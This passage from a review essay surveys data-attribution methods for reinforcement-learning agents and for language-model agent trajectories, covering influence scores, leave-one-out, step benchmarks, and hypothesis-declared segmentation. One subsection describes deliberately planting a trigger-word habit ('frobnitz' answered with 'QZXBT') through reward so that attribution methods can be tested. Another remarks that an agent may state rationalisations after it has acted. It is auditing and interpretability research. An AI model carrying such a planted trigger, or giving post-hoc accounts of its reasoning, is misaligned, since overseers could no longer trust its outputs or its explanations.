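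Hu and colleagues traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another car on a simulated highway. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, in almost any traffic. Later, the most influential records came from situations like the one being explained, with a car close ahead. Near the end, the influence scores were mostly noise. So even though each record was a single step, the influential ones came to form a recognisable group, and for part of training they were also the ones that resembled the situation being explained.

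The researchers also deleted harmful records, which often had badly wrong advantage estimates, such as a positive one for moving away from the goal. Filtering them out in every round let agents match ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds across six environments, averaged over three seeds. Random filtering did worse than no filtering. Using the method to make a language model less toxic cut total computing time to about a quarter.

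These are good results for training but weaker evidence for the explanations. The deletions were based on the scores for overall improvement, so they don't test whether the scores for a single action are right. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, meaning the scores don't correspond to what would have happened without the record.

In *RL-IF*, a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with actual retraining. They deleted groups of records, retrained over two rounds with fresh data, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and real effects. For TracIn, the gradient method that *A Snapshot of Influence* is based on, the correlation was 0.055 in Ant and 0.138 in HalfCheetah. Their own estimator, which follows each record's effect through later updates, reached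 0.19 and 0.22, which are still low. The test is a little hard on the earlier method, which aims only to describe a single round. Filtering with the new estimator nevertheless reduced the experience needed by 43% on average, so scores can improve training without predicting the effects of deletion very accurately.

Liu and colleagues also found records in a lunar-landing game that looked harmful within one round but helped over several. The question itself is sometimes ambiguous, because deleting a record from online training can mean two things. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes between replaying all the later data unchanged and letting the changed agent collect different data. Rege constructs a simple example in which the same record helps under one definition and harms under the other. The two definitions are equivalent in offline training.

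### Planting a behaviour

The most convincing test of an attribution method is to plant a known cause in the data and check whether the method finds it. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, did this by training a small language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a warm-up on ten examples, the model went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200, some responses containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus, which made them the known cause of the habit.

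Nautiyal had confirmed in a very similar earlier set-up that the rewarded responses were a cause of the habit. Retraining without them lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses changed nothing. On the first seed, about 65% of test prompts still triggered the habit, because the warm-up had also taught it.

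About 40% of the responses that the gradient methods ranked highest were true causes, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by the size of the gradient, without reference to the habit, worked about as well, and on two of the three seeds it matched or beat the best targeted method. The scores applied to whole training steps, so every response within a step received the same score. Among the steps that contained useful training signals, no method did meaningfully better than chance, so the methods identified when the model was learning but not what taught it the habit.

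Scoring each response separately made the results unstable. The main gradient score ranked responses with the habit above those without it 62% of the time in one sample from a trained model, but 53% in a fresh sample from the same model (chance is 50%). The gradients of the trigger word alone gave the most consistent signal, pointing in the expected direction on all three seeds. This is some evidence for using smaller units, though a single nonsense word is about as distinct as a behaviour can be.

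Nautiyal also points out that searching the responses for "QZXBT" would find nearly all the planted causes, so the test can't show whether attribution adds anything to a search for resemblance.

For segments of recorded games, we could plant a cause that looks different from its effect. For example, we could add an unusual rock to Seaquest and insert a 15-step detour into each of 100 long recordings. In each detour, the submarine passes the rock on the left and receives a large penalty, so the agent should learn to pass it on the right. A method based on resemblance will return recordings of submarines going right, whereas one that detects influence should return the detours to the left.

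We would first need to check, over several seeds, that removing the detours eliminates the habit and that removing equally many random segments does not. We could then score each method by the share of its returned steps that belong to a planted detour. If each recording has 1,000 steps, a method that returns exactly the right 100 episodes scores 1.5%. A method that returns the right 30-step windows scores 50% if each detour fits inside one window, and 25% if each is split across two. Methods that detect behavioural boundaries should score higher than these windows, and a comparison with random segments of the same lengths would show how much of any advantage comes from using shorter pieces.

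Variations could test the other difficulties. Planting two different detours, each enough to teach the habit, would show whether a method detects redundant causes. Putting the penalty 50 steps after the rock would show whether it can trace a chain of values back to the mistake. In a small maze with an agent that stores its values in a table, we could compute the effect of every deletion by replaying the log, without planting anything, and then check the accuracy of estimates that need less computation.

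## How are the long runs of language-model agents divided for explanation?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to run a command, search a website or edit a file. Its trajectory is a series of messages: the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. These messages are much easier to read than a Seaquest recording, where a viewer has to work out what the submarine was doing from pictures and joystick moves.

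A run can be hard to follow even when each step is readable. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (Wei, 2026) gives the example of an agent repairing a program that cleans up web pages. The program was returning elements in reverse order, and the agent tried four explanations for the bug in turn.

| The agent's hypothesis | Its own test |
|---|---|
| The program reads an element's children from last to first | failed |
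| Inserting a child updates the tree but not a separate list of children | passed |
| A bundled component reports children differently from version 1.1 of the library html5lib | failed |
| A function closes the first open element instead of the last | passed |

The agent found the cause only with its fourth hypothesis, although the second had also passed its test. The longest of the four stretches was nearly six times as long as the shortest, so fixed-length windows would have mixed some of them. Dividing the run into single steps doesn't help much either because, as Wei points out, the same test command can be decisive under one hypothesis and irrelevant under another.

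### The run, not the training

Most methods for these agents explain a run by examining its history h, not the training data D behind the policy, in the notation $a_t = \pi_{\theta(D)}(s_t(h))$. They might show that a certain message led an agent to cancel a booking, but not which training examples taught it to respond to such messages that way. The term "trajectory attribution" obscures this difference, because Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, use it for ranking the parts of the current run, whereas elsewhere in this text it means tracing a decision to training trajectories.

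The history deserves more attention here than in Seaquest because a language-model agent usually reads the transcript of its run before each action, so an instruction from 50 messages ago can still affect it directly. Experiments also need little compute, because researchers can delete a message from the transcript and recalculate the probability of the action without retraining the network.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, divide the run into *components*, each of which is one observation or one action. They reveal the components to the model one at a time and record how much each raises the log-probability of the action a that the agent eventually took:

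$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

They then search the highest-scoring components for the sentences responsible for the action. A sentence scores well if removing it makes the action less likely and if the sentence alone makes the action likely. In one of their eight hand-built cases, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

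### Ranking the components

Eight cases are too few to compare methods. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,351 trajectories, each with one target action. In 409 of them this action advances the user's task, in 532 it is unsafe, and in 410 it is a refusal. For each trajectory, a method has to rank all the components before the target action by how much they contributed to it. A component can be a system instruction, a user message, a retrieved memory or a reply, and a tool call and its result together count as one component.

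A language model does the annotation in three steps. It identifies the action to be explained, picks exactly one earlier component as the root cause, and, for some unsafe actions, marks a chain of other components that contributed to the action. A program then checks that the chosen components exist and are in the right order, and a language model checks whether they fit the definitions. A language model repairs annotations that fail. The paper's list of contributions mentions human review, but its description of the procedure includes no human step.

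Chen and colleagues tested two simple methods, the incremental method of Qian and colleagues and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out deletes each component in turn from the full history and measures how far the probability of the action falls. In a made-up example of how the two methods can disagree, an airline's agent has just cancelled a booking, and the log-probability of that action given the whole history is −1.

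| Component | Once revealed | Gain | If deleted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the airline's rules | −30 | – | −2 | 1 |
| customer's request, with the booking number | −12 | 18 | −3 | 2 |
| booking record that the agent looked up | −9 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| customer's "yes, cancel it" | −1 | 8 | −9 | 8 |

The incremental method selects the request, which first made the cancellation plausible. Leave-one-out selects the confirmation. Deleting the request has little effect because the booking record repeats the number. Similarly, deleting one of two redundant clusters from the training data may leave a decision unchanged.

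In the benchmark results below, each score is the share of trajectories in which the method ranked the annotated component first. The paper scores 1,349 of the 1,351 trajectories. The last column shows the score of a trivial rule that always chooses the component immediately before the action, calculated from the paper's count of trajectories where that component is the annotated one.

| Action explained | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Last component |
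|---|---|---|---|
| advances the task | 0.621 | 0.372 | 0.286 |
| unsafe | 0.341 | 0.541 | 0.356 |
| refusal | 0.154 | 0.697 | 0.501 |
| all | 0.369 | 0.537 | 0.379 |

Overall, the incremental method does slightly worse than the trivial rule. Leave-one-out beats the rule, but mostly when the annotated component is close to the action. For unsafe actions, it finds the component 85% of the time when nothing separates the two and 37% of the time when something does. For actions that advance the task, the figures are 100% and 12%. The 100% is easier to reach because those cases typically have only two candidates, the system instruction and the user's request.

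Many of the runs are short. Mean length ranges from about 7 to 22 components across the benchmark's subsets, and the longest run has 97. The annotated cause lies an average of two to four components before the action.

The labels are a bigger concern than the lengths. The annotation never tests whether changing a component would change the agent's action, so the benchmark measures agreement with a language model's reading of the log. If leave-one-out correctly found that the agent would have acted differently without the customer's "yes", but the annotator had chosen the request, the benchmark would still mark it wrong.

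### One action, several questions

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, use a similar airline example to argue that what explains a cancellation depends on the question asked about it. The airline's rules explain why the agent was allowed to cancel, and the customer's request explains where it got the booking number. Their benchmark therefore attaches a question to each action, 1,396 in all. The questions concern the policy behind an action, the origin of a value it used, the spread of an error and the source of unsafe behaviour.

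One method compares the agent's real action with an alternative that leaves out the thing being asked about, such as proceeding without a particular booking number. It measures how sensitive the choice between them is to each word of the history, and gives more weight to words related to the question. An outside auditor often has no access to the agent's own network, so small public models do the calculation. A system combining three of these models found the annotated source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the best large commercial model.

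Using a stand-in model makes the explanation less certain because it shows what would influence the stand-in, not necessarily the acting model. In the same tests, leave-one-out ranked the right source first in 45% of cases with one small model and 32% with another. A baseline that appears to work like the incremental method scored 26% with the first model and 0.1% with the second. Liu and colleagues say they trace an action's basis in the visible record, not the causes inside the acting model.

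### Steps, components and segments

A single step is the most precise answer an explanation can give, but people often disagree about which step it should be. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Annotators looked for the earliest step that introduced the decisive, never-repaired error. When two people annotated the same run, they chose the same step 40% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38% of the time. Two experts settled disagreements before the labels became final. The best automatic method found the exact step in 24% of runs and came within five steps in 37%.

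One of their examples suggests why it is hard to agree on the exact step where an agent went wrong. A travel-planning agent mistook nightly hotel prices for two-night totals in five consecutive steps, all part of one output. The official answer is the first of these steps, though the hotel the agent eventually chose appears in the second. A segment covering all five would have been a better answer.

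Dividing a run into components avoids some arbitrary cuts, at least in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, where a component keeps a tool call and its result together. Fixed-length pieces can separate the two, a problem that *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) raises when discussing how to judge the quality of long runs. But a component is only one exchange, and an agent may need dozens of exchanges to test one hypothesis.

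A language model usually marks the longer segments after reading the finished run. *HISR* (2026), a method for assigning training rewards, prompts the model to cut the run wherever the agent's intention or sub-goal changes. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) locates failures using two levels, subtasks and the individual agent steps within them.

Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2026) checked such segments against human judgement in *AgentPProf*. They had OpenAI's coding agent Codex divide 405 runs into named, nested stretches and compared these with 2,948 stages that people had marked. Codex scored 0.764 out of 1 on a measure of whether the same operations ended up together, but only 0.480 on exact boundaries. Most errors came from splitting a human-marked stage into smaller pieces, which harms an explanation less than merging unrelated work.

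The advantage of grouping steps over examining them singly is clearest in three failed attempts to set up a Git server. The agents performed 105 authentication operations, and 102 of them were labelled "run". Another 97 unrelated operations had the same label, so it did not distinguish the two groups. Grouping the operations by purpose showed that authentication made up 21% of the operations but 46% of the text the model processed. This explains where the effort went, but not why the agents kept trying.

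Reading the finished run doesn't determine how long a segment should be. On a different dataset of computer tasks, Codex, given the same instruction, marked much coarser segments than the human annotators had, and its grouping score fell to 0.448. A statistical method with no language model scored 0.786. The *HISR* prompt includes an instruction to produce more segments with fewer turns each. Such an instruction works like the penalty β in changepoint methods, but its exact value is unknown.

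### Boundaries that the agent declares

Wei asks a coding agent to mark the boundaries while it works, by stating a checkable hypothesis about the cause of the problem whenever it adopts a new one. Each stated hypothesis opens a segment, which lasts until the next one or the end of the run. The median segment has 16 messages, and one in ten has more than 61. Stating the hypotheses adds about 10% to what the agent writes. The method can't be used on old recordings, because the agent has to receive the instruction before the run begins.

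A reviewer model that had seen the correct solution helped create some of the boundaries. If an agent failed the hidden tests twice, the reviewer rejected its current hypothesis and suggested a new direction. Changes of direction may therefore be clearer in these runs than in ordinary ones.

The declarations are trivial to find in the log, so Wei removed them and tested whether the remaining actions still fitted the hypotheses. If an agent had declared K hypotheses, Wei cut its run into K blocks. A separate language model saw one block at a time, together with all K hypotheses, and had to choose which hypothesis the agent had been pursuing. Guessing would succeed 1/K of the time. All the wrong options came from the same run, so recognising the project or the task did not help.

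For comparison, the same model also matched K blocks of equal length from each run. The test covered 374 runs.

| | Declared blocks | Equal-length blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.495 | 0.431 |
| Word matching | 0.316 | 0.305 |
| Chance | 0.208 | 0.208 |

The declared blocks did better than equal-length blocks in 162 runs, worse in 100 and equally well in 112. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two kinds of block were equally good (p = 0.0002). But the advantage is small, since equal-length blocks achieve 78% of the declared blocks' improvement over chance.

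The comparison is slightly biased in both directions. The equal-length blocks were made using the number of declared hypotheses, which an ordinary fixed window wouldn't have. When a block covered two hypotheses, the correct answer was the one that governed more of it. On the other hand, the test skipped very short blocks, which are the hardest to match, and more of those were declared blocks.

The *lexical baseline*, shown in the word-matching row, uses no language model. It compares the words in a block with those in each hypothesis, giving more weight to words that are rare in that run. It beats chance because an agent investigating a function tends to mention its name. Its scores are almost the same for both kinds of block, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain why the declared blocks did better. Wei concludes that the declared boundaries produce blocks whose actions belong together under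 one explanation. This is plausible, but a language model also recognises related topics that share no words, so the declared blocks might have done better only because they are more consistent about which part of the program they deal with.

The boundaries an agent declares are hard to find without asking it. A rule that cuts after every test command matched 4 of 40 declared boundaries, and a looser rule that cuts after any kind of check matched 29. Random cuts would have matched about as many in each case (5.6 and 29.4). Wei also marked 62 boundaries by hand in 13 runs without seeing the declarations, and matched 24 of the 40, compared with 11.5 expected by chance. However, Wei knew what the study was looking for, and so was not a neutral annotator.

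### Does the declaration mark the change?

Wei moved every boundary in a second sample of 502 segments by the same number of messages and repeated the matching test, for which chance was 0.102.

| Shift in messages | −8 | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.165 | 0.223 | 0.271 | 0.219 | 0.169 | 0.153 | 0.125 |

The score peaks two messages before the declaration. The scores two messages before and after that peak are nearly equal, at 0.223 and 0.219. Wei didn't test whether the peak differs reliably from the score at the declared position. The gap is about 26 of the 502 segments, so it could be partly due to chance.

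If the peak is real, the obvious explanation is that the agent changes direction before it writes the change down, as Wei also suggests. Another possible explanation is that the message just before a declaration often contains the evidence that prompted it. Suppose the agent opens a file, notices a suspicious function and declares that this function is the cause. Moving the boundary back puts the file in the new block, where it makes the hypothesis easier to recognise, even if the agent had no hypothesis when it opened the file. The shifted boundaries can't distinguish these two cases, but in either case it would be sensible for an explanation to include the few messages before a declaration.

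A delay of two messages would matter little in a segment of 16. Undeclared changes are a more serious risk, because an agent could give up on a hypothesis and do something else for 20 messages before declaring the next one. Wei reports that only 2 of 2,720 segments contain more than one distinct hypothesis, but that count includes only declared hypotheses, so it would miss these changes. A language model reviewed 50 segments and found 49 coherent, which is somewhat better evidence.

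An agent's declarations are useful for deciding where to cut a run, but they are much weaker evidence of why it acted. The matching test shows that the actions resemble those we would expect from the hypothesis, but an agent that acted first and then made up a fitting hypothesis would also pass.

Researchers could test directly whether a language-model agent's declared hypothesis influences what it does next. They could stop a run just after the declaration, replace the hypothesis with a different plausible one, and let the agent continue several times. They would also need several continuations with the original hypothesis, because the agent may act differently each time anyway. If the agent inspects the same files and runs the same tests whichever hypothesis it reads, the declaration had little influence.
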